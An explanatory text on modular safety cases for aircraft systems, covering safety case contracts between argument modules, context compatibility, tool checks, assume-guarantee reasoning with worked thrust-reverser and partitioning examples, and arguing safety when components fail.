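The level of detail in a module's claims matters as well as their number. A platform team could publish one broad claim that applications cannot disturb one another, or separate claims about memory, processor time and communications. An application team that depends only on memory protection could rely on the memory claim alone, and might have nothing to recheck when the platform team replaces the communications hardware. However, separate claims give the platform team more to maintain, and it has to consider who may be relying on each one.

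SCSC observes that the author of the overall argument may prefer to see as much of a module as possible, while the module's author may want to protect intellectual property. One compromise is to share the module's full argument for information only and let other modules refer only to its published interface.

An integrator who reads a module this way may find a useful private claim. Fenn and colleagues say the integrator should ask the module's owner to make it public, and that only the owner should be able to change whether a claim is public. They suggest enforcing this rule with software. They also suggest marking public claims that no other module uses in a particular safety case, so that engineers can ignore them when assessing a change's effects. If the owner changes the scope or context of a public claim, SCSC advises considering a new identifier, so that other teams do not mistake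 the revised claim for the one they relied on.

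## Joining modules with a safety case contract

Two modules with complete interfaces are still separate arguments. Someone, usually the integrator who assembles the whole system, has to establish that a claim in one supports a claim in the other and record why. In 2001, Kelly proposed a procedure for this and a format for the contract that records the result.

### Matching goals and checking the match

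In the thrust reverser example, the reverser's module requires the claim that the thrust readings it receives are correct and at most 50 milliseconds old. Suppose the engine controller's module has a public goal that its readings are correct and at most 30 milliseconds old when it sends them, and the platform's module has a public goal that messages arrive unaltered within 10 milliseconds.

The engineers start by matching the goals requiring support in the reverser's module with the public goals in the controller's module. They then do the same in the other direction, because the controller's argument may rely on the reverser, for example to report correctly whether it is deployed. Kelly allows two modules to support each other, provided the argument does not become circular.

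A match can be partial. The controller's claim covers a reading only up to the moment of sending, so the reverser's claim also needs the platform's claim. Kelly's procedure joins modules in pairs, so the engineers could join the reverser's module to the controller's and then the result to the platform's. Kelly says the order does not matter.

The engineers next check that the context and evidence in the modules are consistent. Kelly admits that this step is "easily stated but in reality hard to satisfy", partly because different kinds of evidence describe the same system in different ways. A failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. A fault tree starts from a dangerous event and works back to the failures that could cause it. The same failure, such as a stuck valve, may appear in both. The two analyses are inconsistent if one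 assumes that the crew will notice the stuck valve and the other assumes that they won't.

Models can conflict too. A software team may describe its program as a set of states that outside events move it between. The system team has its own description of those events, and the two descriptions have to agree. Kelly regarded the consistency of safety analyses and the consistency of models as significant problems in their own right.

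Finally, the engineers resolve cross-references between the modules in both directions. If the reverser's module refers to the controller's definition of thrust, for instance, they check that the controller's module contains that definition.

SCSC kept these three steps in its 2021 standard and added a fourth, in which the engineers confirm that the supporting goals are relevant and sufficient. In the example, a reading is at most 30 + 10 = 40 milliseconds old when it arrives, which is within the limit of 50. If messages could take 25 milliseconds, a reading could be 55 milliseconds old. The controller's and platform's claims would both be true, and their contexts might be consistent, but the two claims together would not support the reverser's claim.

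### The contract table

Kelly's contract is a table with the fields below. The last column shows how the engineers might complete it for the reverser.

| Field | What the engineers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participant modules | The modules they are joining | Reverser, controller and platform |
| Goals matched | Each goal requiring support, the module that requires it, the module that addresses it, and the goal that does so | The reverser's goal about readings at most 50 milliseconds old, matched with the controller's goal about age at sending and the platform's goal about delivery |
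| Collective context | Context, assumptions and models that they hold to be consistent | The definition of thrust; the processor on which both programs run |
| Collective evidence | Evidence that they hold to be consistent | The controller's timing tests; the platform's analysis of message delays |
| Resolved cross-references | Each item that one module cites from another, with its source and sink modules | The controller's definition of thrust, which the reverser's module cites |

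When engineers later modify or replace a module, they can check the new version against the table. SCSC's version of the table is almost the same, but it also names the interface each module uses. It replaces the labels "source" and "sink" with clearer ones for the module that declares an item and the module that refers to it.

### Problems on the mission computer

The Industrial Avionics Working Group tried to use Kelly's table in its modular safety case for an aircraft's mission computer. Fenn and colleagues report that the group was unsure exactly what the table was meant to cover and struggled to fit in all the necessary information.

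The table left out the reasoning from one goal to another. In the reverser example, the table lists all three timing claims but has no field for the sum that connects them. The reasoning can be much longer than a sum, and Fenn and colleagues point out that it may need its own context and assumptions, as it would inside a module.

The table was also separate from the argument diagrams. When a diagram showed no support for a goal, a reader could not see that a contract supported it or which modules the contract joined. The goal still had the diamond that marks an undeveloped claim, even after the engineers had agreed on the contract.

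Away goals would have made the link visible, but only by fixing the supporting module in advance.

These findings come from engineers' experience on one full-scale system. Fenn and colleagues give no figures for the effort the tables took or the mistakes they caused. Still, the missing field for reasoning is a defect in the format and would affect any project whose goals do not match exactly.

### A contract written as an argument

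The group solved this by writing each contract in GSN, as a special kind of module. An away goal at the top repeats the claim that needs support. One or more away goals beneath it repeat the public goals that provide the support, with a strategy in between if the reasoning needs one. A justification explains why the lower claims establish the upper one. For the reverser, the strategy would be to add the longest delivery time to the age a reading has when the controller sends it.

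Fenn and colleagues explain that the module that needs support refers only to the contract, so replacing the supporting module later changes only the contract. The contract also shows the context relevant to each away goal. A goal may have a lot of context, so the group proposed a symbol that stands for a collection of it. Anyone who uses the symbol must still list what the collection contains.

The usual ban on adding an argument beneath an away goal needs an exception here, and the group set these rules:

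- In a contract, the author may develop an away goal that refers to a goal requiring support.
- Even in a contract, the author may not develop an away goal that its own module already supports.
- If a contract supports a goal, the module that contains the goal must not develop it as well.

In the reverser's contract, the engineers can therefore add an argument beneath the reverser's claim but not beneath the controller's or the platform's.

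SCSC adopted the contract module and these rules. It also specifies that a contract module has no interface and cannot offer claims to other modules. A contract can refer only to items in the interfaces visible to it. It may contain smaller modules for long arguments, such as an argument that the contexts are compatible, but modules outside the contract cannot use these smaller modules.

The table is still used for simpler cases. SCSC recommends a contract in GSN when the goals do not correspond exactly and engineers need an argument to connect them. It treats an away goal in an ordinary module as an implicit contract, and says a table should ideally accompany it so that someone checks the rest of the two interfaces.

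### Partitions p, q and r

Fenn and colleagues illustrate the contract module with the partitioning example from the previous section. The applications module needs the claim that the architecture prevents undesired communications, meaning any that do not use predefined mechanisms. The architecture module provides its public goal about partitioning.

One of the two claims concerns applications and the other concerns partitions, so the contract needs further reasons to connect them. One reason is that each application has its own partition. This matters because partitioning does not separate programs inside the same partition. Another is that the predefined channels between partitions carry only communications that the designers intended.

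Whoever writes the contract then collects the context of both claims. This includes the lower-level limit to partitions p and q, which has to appear beside the partitioning goal in the contract.

The join works if there are only two applications, one in p and one in q. Suppose the manufacturer now adds a third in partition r. The wording of both goals stays the same, and every cross-reference still leads to something that exists. The contexts do not contradict each other, because the platform team's argument can cover p and q while the aircraft has applications in p, q and r.

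The join still fails, because the architecture module supports the separation of p and q but not of p and r or of q and r. Nobody has shown that the application in r can't send unwanted data to the other two partitions, or receive it from them.

The integrator could ask the platform team to extend its argument to r. The team would need evidence about r before changing the context to "p, q and r". The integrator could then update the contract.

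Support for r might instead come from another module. For example, if r runs on a separate processor with no connection to the one that runs p and q, a hardware module could show that r cannot communicate with them. The contract would then have two supporting goals, and its strategy would have to cover all three pairs.

If this aircraft does not need the third application, the manufacturer can leave it out, and the applications team can limit its claim to the other two. Moving the third application into partition p would avoid relying on r, but it would be a poor fix because the partitioning would not separate the application from the other program in p.

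### When contexts do not match

Kelly's procedure requires the engineers to agree that the collective context of the modules is consistent. Fenn and colleagues found this "extremely problematic" in practice. Consistency is easiest to show when the contexts match directly, but the group considered it unrealistic to expect this from modules that different teams had written independently about very different subjects.

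For example, an operating system might have several modes. The architecture module might mention these modes in the context of its partitioning claim, but the applications module is unlikely to, because the applications team may not know that the modes exist. Although the contexts do not match, partitioning may still prevent every communication that the applications team is worried about.

The group therefore asked that the contract show that the supporting claim satisfies the supported claim within the context that the supported claim inherits. It must also be possible for the contexts of all the modules to be true at the same time.

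Set notation makes the difference clearer. Let R be the set of cases in which the required claim has to hold, and S the set of cases for which the supporting module has established its claim. The contract needs

R ⊆ S,

meaning that every case in R is also in S. In the partition example, R = {p, q, r} and S = {p, q}. The two sets overlap, so a check that looked only for contradictions might find nothing wrong. But r is in R and not in S, so the support is incomplete.

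The requirement that all contexts can be true together rules out arguments that apply to nothing. If the contexts behind the required claim contradict one another, R is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so R ⊆ S would then hold whatever the supporting module had established.

Such contradictions can involve three modules even when no two of them conflict. Suppose one module contains the claim that a power supply can deliver at most 100 watts, and two others each contain the claim that a piece of equipment sharing that supply draws 60 watts. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, because the two pieces of equipment would draw 120 watts in total. Engineers who join modules in pairs must therefore check each new module against everything they have already combined.

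The integrator may also have to add a claim about the operating system's modes. Suppose the platform team has shown that partitioning works in normal mode, but the applications team needs it to work throughout a flight. The contract then needs a further claim that the operating system stays in normal mode throughout a flight. The two teams may have had no reason to make this claim, so the integrator has to find evidence for it. If the operating system can enter a recovery mode in the air, the join fails unless partitioning also works in that mode.

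Kelly and the group were closer on this than they may appear, since he had said in 2001 that consistency was hard to establish and he co-wrote the group's 2007 paper. The group's conditions improve on his because they specify what a contract has to show when contexts differ. But they do not give engineers a way to find all the relevant context, and Fenn and colleagues listed context compatibility as a problem needing further work.

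Recording context was still a problem in 2021. SCSC calls it "perhaps the most critical aspect" of using modular GSN effectively, and says that in complex systems it is extremely difficult to know which information matters. It suggests checklists based on expert knowledge and well-known errors, such as two components using different units for the same measurement. A checklist may miss subtler mismatches, such as SCSC's example of a test processor that runs at a different speed from the one in the finished system. If the engine controller's team had measured its 30 milliseconds on a faster processor without recording this, the reverser's contract would appear sound, but the readings might arrive too late.

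### What software can check

Large arguments are hard to check by hand. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai (2022) mention an unmanned aircraft system's safety case, one part of which had more than 500 elements. They describe AdvoCATE, a program developed at NASA's Ames Research Center for building and analysing safety cases, and formally define the structures it works with.

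A module of an argument can be defined as a graph with five parts, ⟨N, l, t, d, →⟩. N is the set of nodes, such as goals, strategies and items of context, and → represents the links between them. The functions l give each node's type, wording, status and any extra data. The status can show, for example, that a node is public or that a contract should support it. The functions t give the target of each reference to another module, and d describes the module.

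For an away goal, t gives the pair of a module and a public node inside it. In the group's contract, t maps the lower away goal to (Architecture, Partitioning). Denney and Pai treat a contract as a kind of module, with some of the usual conditions relaxed and others added.

With these definitions, a program can check a collection of modules for two properties. The collection is *well-scoped* if every reference points to something that exists and that the referring module is allowed to use, and the references do not form a cycle. It is *well-formed* if each reference has the right type and data. A program could reject the group's contract if the architecture module had no public goal called Partitioning, or if the away goal pointed to evidence instead of a goal.

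The same program would accept the contract after the manufacturer added partition r. In the formal definition, a node's wording is just a string of characters, so the program cannot detect from the structure that "partitions p and q" leaves out a partition in use.

Authors can attach data to a node, with defined types and permitted values. Denney and Pai's example is a risk labelled with its severity and likelihood. In principle, the two teams could label their goals with the partitions they cover, and a program could then compare {p, q, r} with {p, q} and report that r is missing. Somebody would first have to realise that partitions matter and enter the lists correctly. The comparison wouldn't detect a problem with operating modes if nobody had recorded them.

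Denney and Pai separate checks on an argument's structure from validation of its reasoning. A structural check might confirm that every claim eventually leads to evidence, or that claims of a certain type have at least two independent lines of support. Validation means looking for fallacies, gaps in knowledge, and evidence against the claims, and assessing whether each part is relevant. A partitioning claim linked to a test report about the cockpit lighting would pass the first structural check but fail validation.

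In the joining procedure, a program can therefore handle most of the cross-reference resolution, list unsupported goals and suggest public goals that might match them. Engineers still have to decide whether the contexts are compatible and the support is sufficient. Similarly, Jaradat and colleagues say that a GSN diagram helps engineers find the claims that a system change may affect, but that deciding whether those claims are still valid takes expert judgement.

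## Checking that assumptions and guarantees support each other

Engineers often have to judge whether two claims match by reading them. When the claims describe component behaviour precisely enough, engineers can calculate the answer instead, which is called assume-guarantee reasoning. It applies to the assume-guarantee contracts from the first section, which concern components, but not to the safety case contracts that join arguments.

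The method grew out of attempts to prove programs correct. In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare described a program by a condition that must hold before it starts and another that will then hold when it finishes. This works for a program that runs alone, but programs that run at the same time can affect each other before either finishes. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) dealt with processes that communicate only by sending messages, and specified each one by a pair of assertions. In 1983, Cliff Jones published a method for programs that share variables. A *rely* condition describes how much interference a program can tolerate from others, and a *guarantee* condition limits the interference it causes. Many variants followed, and *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) unified them in one general theory.

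### Meeting, refining and combining contracts

The definitions start from the set of all conceivable behaviours of a system. A behaviour is one complete history of the system's variables, such as every sensor value and thrust reading during a flight. In a contract (A, G), A is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds, and G is the set in which the guarantee holds. A component also corresponds to a set of behaviours, M, which contains everything the component allows to happen. It meets the contract if

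M ∩ A ⊆ G.

The guarantee holds whenever the component's surroundings satisfy the assumption. The contract requires nothing of the component otherwise, for example when the engine sensor drifts out of tolerance.

An impossible assumption makes a contract worthless, just as contradictory contexts do, because every component meets a contract if its assumption A is empty. Benveniste and colleagues call a contract *compatible* if some environment satisfies its assumption, and *consistent* if some component can meet the contract. A proof that a component meets its contract is of little use until engineers have checked that the contract is compatible.

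Engineers also need to know when one contract can replace another. Contract (A₂, G₂) *refines* contract (A₁, G₁) if

A₁ ⊆ A₂ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

The new contract has to assume no more than the old one and guarantee no less. Suppose the old controller assumes that its sensor is accurate to within 2%, and guarantees that readings reach the reverser within 40 milliseconds. A new controller that tolerates errors of 3% and delivers readings within 30 milliseconds has a contract that refines the old one. A controller that delivers readings within 20 milliseconds but tolerates errors of only 1% does not, despite its faster guarantee, because that guarantee doesn't apply when the sensor is wrong by 1.5%, which the old contract covers.

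Comparing the guarantees requires both contracts to be in *saturated* form, in which G also includes every behaviour outside A. Saturating a contract makes explicit that the component has no obligations when the assumption fails, and does not change which components meet the contract.

When engineers connect two components, they need a contract for the pair. With ¬X for all the behaviours outside X, and both contracts saturated, the combined contract (A, G) is

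G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The pair guarantees everything that its two components guarantee. One component may already provide what the other needs, so the pair may need to assume less than A₁ ∩ A₂, the components' combined assumptions. The second part of the formula for A removes the assumptions that are already met in this way.

For example, suppose the reverser assumes that readings are at most 50 milliseconds old, and the controller guarantees to deliver them within 40 milliseconds if its sensor is accurate to within 2%. Take any behaviour in which the sensor is that accurate. If both components meet their guarantees, the readings are fresh enough, so both assumptions hold and the behaviour is in A₁ ∩ A₂. If either component breaks its guarantee, the behaviour is in ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). In both cases it is in A, so the pair needs to assume only that the sensor is accurate, and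 no longer that the readings are fresh.

According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), this is the strongest contract that a system is certain to satisfy if each of its components satisfies its own contract. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin checked the theory in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They showed that these formulas agree with the more general definitions that Benveniste and others gave in terms of components and their surroundings.

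### A calculation with three components

*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2016) uses a small example to explain AGREE, a contract-checking tool from the avionics company Rockwell Collins. Component A takes the system's input, component B takes A's output, and component C adds the outputs of A and B.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | Input below 20 | Output below twice the input |
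| Component B | Input below 20 | Output below the input plus 15 |
| Component C | None | Output equal to the sum of the two inputs |
| Whole system | Input below 10 | Output below 50 |

To show that the system keeps its promise, the tool has to prove four things:

1. The system's assumption implies A's assumption. It does, because any number below 10 is below 20.
2. The system's assumption and A's guarantee imply B's assumption. A's output is below twice a number that is itself below 10, so it is below 20.
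3. These facts and B's guarantee imply C's assumption. C assumes nothing, so this is trivial.
4. All the guarantees together, with the system's assumption, imply that the output is below 50.

The last step depends on the type of number. With whole numbers, the system's input is at most 9. A's output is below 18, so it is at most 17. B's output is below 17 + 15 = 32, so it is at most 31. The largest possible total is therefore 17 + 31 = 48, which meets the system's guarantee.

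The system's guarantee does not hold for real numbers. If the input is 9.9, A may output 19.7 and B may output 34.6, for a total of 54.3. In general, if the input is *x*, A's output is below 2*x* and B's is below 2*x* + 15, so the total is below 4*x* + 15. As the input approaches 10, the total can approach 55. Cofer and colleagues do not state whether the numbers are whole or real, but the system's guarantee follows from the components' contracts only if they are whole.

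Whether the contracts fit together also depends on how the components are connected. If B took its input directly from the system instead of from A, its output would be below 25. The total would then be below 45, and the promise would hold for real numbers as well. A reader cannot tell from the four contracts alone whether they fit together, so the context of any claim about the system's output should include the connections and the number type.

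Deriving the limit of 4*x* + 15 requires eliminating the outputs of A and B, which are internal to the system. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes this elimination as the main computational problem in combining contracts. The method depends on the language of the contracts, since eliminating a variable from inequalities differs from eliminating one from statements about sequences of events.

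AGREE analyses a design one level at a time, using only the contracts of the parts immediately below, so it does not have to analyse the entire design at once. Cofer and colleagues tried this on the controller of a drug infusion pump. With the controller as a single model, the tool had proved 12 of 19 properties after more than an hour. With the model divided by contracts, the analysis took 4 minutes 33 seconds. These computing times exclude the engineers' work in writing the contracts.

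Writing the contracts also exposed errors. Some problems appeared as soon as engineers translated the English requirements into the tool's language. In other cases, the tool showed that no component could meet the requirements as written, so the contract was inconsistent in Benveniste and colleagues' sense. Some requirements were also hard to divide between components because high-level requirements contained details of the low-level design.

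### When each component relies on the other

In the AGREE example, B relies on A but A does not rely on B, so engineers can check the components in order. With the simplest rule for two components, engineers likewise prove that the first has a property in any surroundings that satisfy some assumption, and then prove that the second satisfies that assumption. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that this rule does not support circular reasoning but has been useful in practice.

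Many real components rely on each other. Suppose the engine controller keeps thrust within a limit if the reverser reports its position correctly, and the reverser reports its position correctly if thrust stays within the limit. These two guarantees alone do not logically imply that either condition will hold, because "P if Q" and "Q if P" are both true when P and Q are both false.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two tiny programs to show when assumptions and guarantees can support each other. The variables *c* and *d* both start at 0. One program repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. The first guarantees that *c* always equals 0, assuming that *d* always does. The second guarantees that *d* always equals 0, assuming that *c* always does. When the programs run together, both variables stay at 0, so both guarantees hold.

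If "eventually equals 1" replaces "always equals 0", each program still meets its contract, because it will copy a 1 if the other variable becomes 1. But neither variable ever becomes 1.

The two cases differ because any failure of the claim that *c* always equals 0 happens at a particular moment. If either variable ever changed from 0, one of them would have to change first, and the program responsible would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its contract rules out. The claim "eventually equals 1" has no such moment of failure, because however long the variables have stayed at 0, one of them might still change later.

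Computer scientists call the first kind of claim a *safety property*, even if it has nothing to do with harm, and a claim that something will eventually happen a *liveness property*. A liveness failure can still be dangerous. If a controller sends a thrust reading only after the reverser reports its position, and the reverser reports its position only after it receives a reading, both will wait forever. Engineers can often avoid the problem by setting a deadline, which turns the liveness property into a safety property. "The reverser reports its position within 100 milliseconds" is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite moment. The two components could not both meet such a deadline while each waits for the other, so the check would expose the fault.

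Abadi and Lamport originally wrote contracts as an ordinary implication, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". This allows a component to break its guarantee first, as long as its surroundings break the assumption later. A real component could not take advantage of this, because it would have to predict what its surroundings would do. But contracts are easier to combine in a stricter form, which requires that for every *n*, if the assumption has held through step *n*, the guarantee must hold through step *n* + 1.

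The controller and the reverser can then support each other, by induction:

- At the start, thrust is within its limit and the reported position is correct.
- Suppose both have remained so through step *n*. Each component's assumption has then held through step *n*, so each must keep its guarantee through step *n* + 1.
- Therefore both guarantees hold at every step.

Engineers must establish each condition this argument uses. If thrust already exceeds the limit when the computer starts, the first line is false. If the controller's output depends on the reverser's output at the same moment, neither component keeps its guarantee for one step longer, and the second line fails. The argument also holds only if both components continue to meet their contracts. A hardware fault can stop a component from doing so at any step, so the safety case needs separate assumptions about failed components.

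Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem they knew of that handled such circles for safety properties. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) recounts that Stark proposed a rule for liveness properties that required engineers to avoid circles, and that McMillan later found one that permits them.

### Mutual support between argument modules

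Two safety case modules can also refer to each other without circular reasoning. Suppose the reverser module's claim that the reverser acts safely depends on the controller module's claim that readings arrive on time. The controller module's claim that the engine never produces too much reverse thrust depends in turn on the reverser module's claim that the reverser reports its position correctly. A diagram of the modules would show an arrow in each direction.

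Modules can depend on each other without their claims forming a circle. The claim about timing may rest on measurements of the controller, and the claim about position may rest on tests of a position sensor. Neither claim depends on the claim it helps to support. The engineers therefore have to trace dependencies between claims, not just between modules.

The reasoning would be circular if the timing claim rested on the claim that the reverser acts safely. The engineers could then look for separate evidence for one of the claims or use the induction above. The induction does not make the written argument circular, because each component's claim is conditional. One team shows that the controller meets its contract, and another shows the same for the reverser, without either having to assume that the other component behaves correctly. A separate argument, perhaps in the interactions module,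 then uses both results to conclude that the two components stay safe together.

### When claims are uncertain

The proofs so far treat assumptions and guarantees as either true or false. Evidence from tests usually leaves some doubt, and the doubts accumulate as one claim comes to rest on another. For a guarantee G that depends on an assumption A, a simple limit on the total is

P(G fails) ≤ P(A fails) + P(G fails, given that A holds).

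This is because G can fail either when A also fails or when A holds. The first case cannot be more likely than the failure of A. The second has probability P(A holds) × P(G fails, given that A holds), which cannot exceed P(G fails, given that A holds).

Suppose the engine sensor has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being out of tolerance during a flight. Suppose also that when the sensor is within tolerance, the controller has at most a 2 in 10,000 chance of sending a bad reading. The total chance of a bad reading is then at most 3 in 10,000. If the reverser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting wrongly when its readings are good, its total chance of acting wrongly is at most 4 in 10,000.

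The limit holds even if the failures are related, such as when heat affects both the sensor and the controller. It is therefore safer than multiplying the chances of success, which is valid only if the failures are independent or the second probability is conditional on the first success. The limit may be too pessimistic, since a guarantee can hold by luck after its assumption fails. It can also mislead if its probabilities come from different conditions. Tests of the controller on short flights in mild weather do not give its failure rate on long flights in extreme cold. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) builds probabilities into the theory of contracts itself.

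The formula alone provides no assurance when two claims depend on each other. If each component has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when the other works, then by the formula, each component's chance of failure is at most the other's plus 1 in 10,000. Both components could fail every time and still be within those limits.

The step-by-step argument avoids this. Suppose both components start safely. At each step, if both have kept their guarantees so far, the first has at most a chance *p* of breaking its guarantee, and the second at most a chance *q*. One of them has to break its guarantee first, so the chance of any break over *N* steps is at most *N*(*p* + *q*). At ten steps a second, a one-hour flight has 36,000 steps. If *p* and *q* are both one in a trillion, the limit for the flight is about 7 in 100 million, so a failure rate that looks tiny for a single step can be significant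 over a whole flight.

### Finding the assumptions a component needs

All these methods require the assumptions of one component to match the guarantees of another. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, objects that developers who build components for general use don't know what those components will be connected to, so it would take "good fortune or unusual prescience" for each developer to choose exactly the right assumptions and guarantees.

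Rushby describes an approach by Natarajan Shankar that needs less foresight. A component's developers prove that it works in an ideal environment, which they describe only in outline. An integrator can later use any real component that refines this outline. The developers still have to come up with a suitable ideal environment, and if they make it too demanding, they exclude components that would have been safe.

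Rushby therefore suggests calculating the *weakest* assumption under which the component works, the one that excludes as little as possible. In the AGREE example with real numbers, the designer assumed an input below 10, which was not enough to keep the output below 50. Assuming an input below 5 would be enough, but would exclude many safe inputs. For an input *x*, the output is below 4*x* + 15, so the weakest sufficient assumption is that the input is at most 8.75.

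If developers have a detailed design, an algorithm can learn the weakest assumption from it. Earlier in the process, Rushby uses a model checker, a program that searches for ways a design can fail. The developers start with no assumptions, and the model checker finds a case where the design fails. They add an assumption that rules out that case and run the model checker again, repeating these steps until it can verify the design.

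Rushby applies this to a *self-checking pair*, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor sends the same input to two identical processors, which perform the same calculation. A checker compares the results and raises an alarm if they differ. The pair is dangerous if it delivers a wrong result without an alarm. To detect such cases, the model also includes an ideal processor that never fails, which would not be part of the real system.

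An engineer would probably expect trouble if both processors fail in the same way. The search produced four assumptions:

- If both processors are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If the distributor sends different inputs to two working processors, their outputs differ.
- If the distributor sends different inputs and at least one processor is faulty, their outputs differ.
- If both processors receive the same input, it is the correct one.

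The second assumption is easy to miss. Suppose the processors square their input, and the correct input is 3. A faulty distributor sends 2 to one processor and −2 to the other. Both correctly calculate 4, so the checker raises no alarm, although the answer should have been 9. Even a solder joint can give the processors different inputs, because its added resistance may weaken a signal until one processor reads it as a 1 and the other as a 0.

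Rushby thinks a more conventional analysis would probably have missed this case. To keep a model simple, engineers often replace the real calculation with an easy one, such as adding 1. The inputs 2 and −2 would then give 3 and −1, and the checker would detect the difference. Rushby's model checker left the calculation unspecified, so it could cover calculations that give the same output for different inputs.

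Once the engineers know about the problem, they can remove it by having each processor send the checker its input as well as its output, so that the checker raises an alarm if the inputs differ. The first and third assumptions fail only if two faults occur together, which Rushby says engineers may consider improbable. The last assumption remains, and anyone who uses such a pair has to consider whether the distributor could send the same wrong value to both processors.

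The result depends on what the engineers put into the model. For simplicity, Rushby treated the checker as perfect, so the search could not reveal any assumption about it. The judgement that double faults are improbable also needs evidence. It may be reasonable for random hardware faults, but two identical processors could share a design error and give the same wrong answer.

Rushby compares this search with hazard analysis, because each way the design can fail becomes an assumption when negated. The method helps with interactions along known connections, but partitioning, or something like it, still has to rule out unintended connections. In 2011, Rushby judged it generally infeasible to guarantee critical properties by reasoning about components separately, and presented these techniques as directions for research.

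### What a proof leaves for the safety case

Even a correct proof is about a model of the component. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which is about commitments by AI agents, an agent records a payment as within budget. A proof can show that the recorded amount never exceeds the budget, but not that the seller charged no extra fees. Likewise, a proof about the controller's timing applies to the real controller only if its processor is as fast as the one in the model.

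*Explicit Assumptions*, by Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, describes how engineers dealt with such gaps on a large system called Project X in the paper. One of its programs had about 61,000 lines of SPARK, a language designed so that tools can prove properties of the code, and 26,000 lines of C, which those tools could not analyse. When SPARK code called a C function, the proof assumed that the function behaved in certain ways, but the tools did not list those assumptions in their results.

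The engineers wrote out the list themselves and found another way to check each item:

| Assumption about the C code | How the engineers checked it |
|---|---|
| Both languages use the same data types | They generated both sets of definitions from a single description |
| Functions have no side effects | An automated checker enforced coding rules |
| The code does not interact with other tasks | Reviewers followed a checklist |
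| Functions do what their contracts require | Reviewers read the code, and engineers tested it |
| The code causes no run-time errors | Engineers tested it |

Kanig and colleagues report that the approach was reliable in practice, but that it took considerable time, money and paperwork to keep the argument up to date. They propose that each tool should report its results in the form

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → C,

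which means that claim C holds if all the listed assumptions do. A program could then combine the results of proofs, tests and reviews, and find which claims still rest on something unchecked. If an assumption turned out to be false, the program could list every claim that depended on it. Engineers would still have to verify the assumptions, and the statements would have to be precise. A claim that "module M is correct", for example, would be too vague to use.

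Sljivo (2018), in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, sets out the argument that should accompany a component contract. One example is a system that estimates how much fuel is left in a truck. If the gauge shows more fuel than the tank contains, the engine may stop unexpectedly on a motorway. The safety case first has to show that the contract correctly expresses the safety requirement. It then needs an argument for each of three claims:

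- The contract is sufficiently complete.
- The component's surroundings satisfy the contract's assumptions.
- The parts inside the component together provide what the contract guarantees.

For the last two claims, Sljivo uses away goals that refer to the modules about neighbouring components and internal parts. Tools such as AGREE can supply much of the evidence, since these claims concern how contracts fit together. Evidence of completeness must come from elsewhere, because a tool that checks the written contract cannot detect what is missing from it. In the truck, the estimate may become too inaccurate if a signal from the engine is more than 0.3 seconds old. A contract that limited the signal's error but not its age could pass every formal check, and the gauge could still mislead the driver.

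Sljivo also supports each contract with evidence that the real component meets it. He distinguishes contracts that apply wherever a component is used from those that apply only in particular systems, which matters when engineers reuse the component.

Bates and colleagues explain where component contracts belong in a modular safety case, distinguishing contracts between a component and its parts from contracts between components at the same level. In the first kind, the component's requirements on a part become goals requiring support in the component's module. The part's module has to establish these goals, and when it does, the engineers record the match in a safety case contract.

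Contracts between components at the same level restrict how those components interact. Bates and colleagues derive the restrictions by considering what each interaction does, when it happens and what values it carries. They suggest that the interactions module should contain an argument that these contracts are correct, complete and valid.

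## Arguing safety when a module fails

The contracts in the previous section mostly describe what components do while they work, but a safety case must also cover what happens when they fail. Rushby's *Modular Certification* (revised 2002) begins with a reason to doubt that engineers can cover failures one component at a time.

Engineers define an interface by what passes between two components in normal operation, but much of certification is about malfunctions. A faulty component may affect others by a route that no interface lists.

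Rushby uses Concorde's tyres as an example. They had a mechanical interface with the runway and a thermal one with the aircraft, because they gave off heat after the undercarriage retracted. Engineers could derive requirements from normal operation for the tyres' strength, their ability to disperse water, and the weight and take-off speed they had to withstand. These requirements don't cover a tyre that bursts and throws debris at the wing, rupturing a fuel tank, as happened on the flight that crashed near Paris in July 2000.

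The same tyre might pose no such hazard on another aircraft. Engineers can only find out by examining the tyre and the aircraft together, which is how certification traditionally works. Rushby concludes that modular certification is infeasible in its most general form, where engineers would certify a component in isolation and then combine the result with a separate argument about the rest of the aircraft.

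The idea also fails when restricted to software, because nobody can judge control software without considering the equipment it controls. Rushby therefore defends a narrower form of the idea for programs that share computers. Engineers still certify each program for its function on a particular aircraft, but they rely on assumptions about the other programs instead of examining those programs directly. They then show that each program satisfies the assumptions made about it.

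This approach has three elements. Partitioning ensures that a faulty program can affect others only by sending them wrong data or performing its own function incorrectly. Assume-guarantee reasoning connects what each program needs with what the others provide. Separate guarantees for normal and abnormal operation extend that reasoning to failures.

### Guarantees that survive a failure

Rushby distinguishes verification, which shows that things work correctly, from certification, which must also show that they cannot go badly wrong while other things are going wrong. The reverser team's assumptions about the engine controller must therefore include how it behaves after it fails.

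Avionics engineers already design this way. The reverser may normally use the controller's thrust data, but it also checks that the data is intact and recent, and does something safe if it is not. Some functions can be safe whatever the others do, even if a failed component appears to act maliciously. Engineers call such designs *Byzantine fault-tolerant*. Many functions, however, need at least a minimal assumption about the others. For example, the reverser may have to assume that the engine never runs out of control, which the controller's own certification has to establish anyway.

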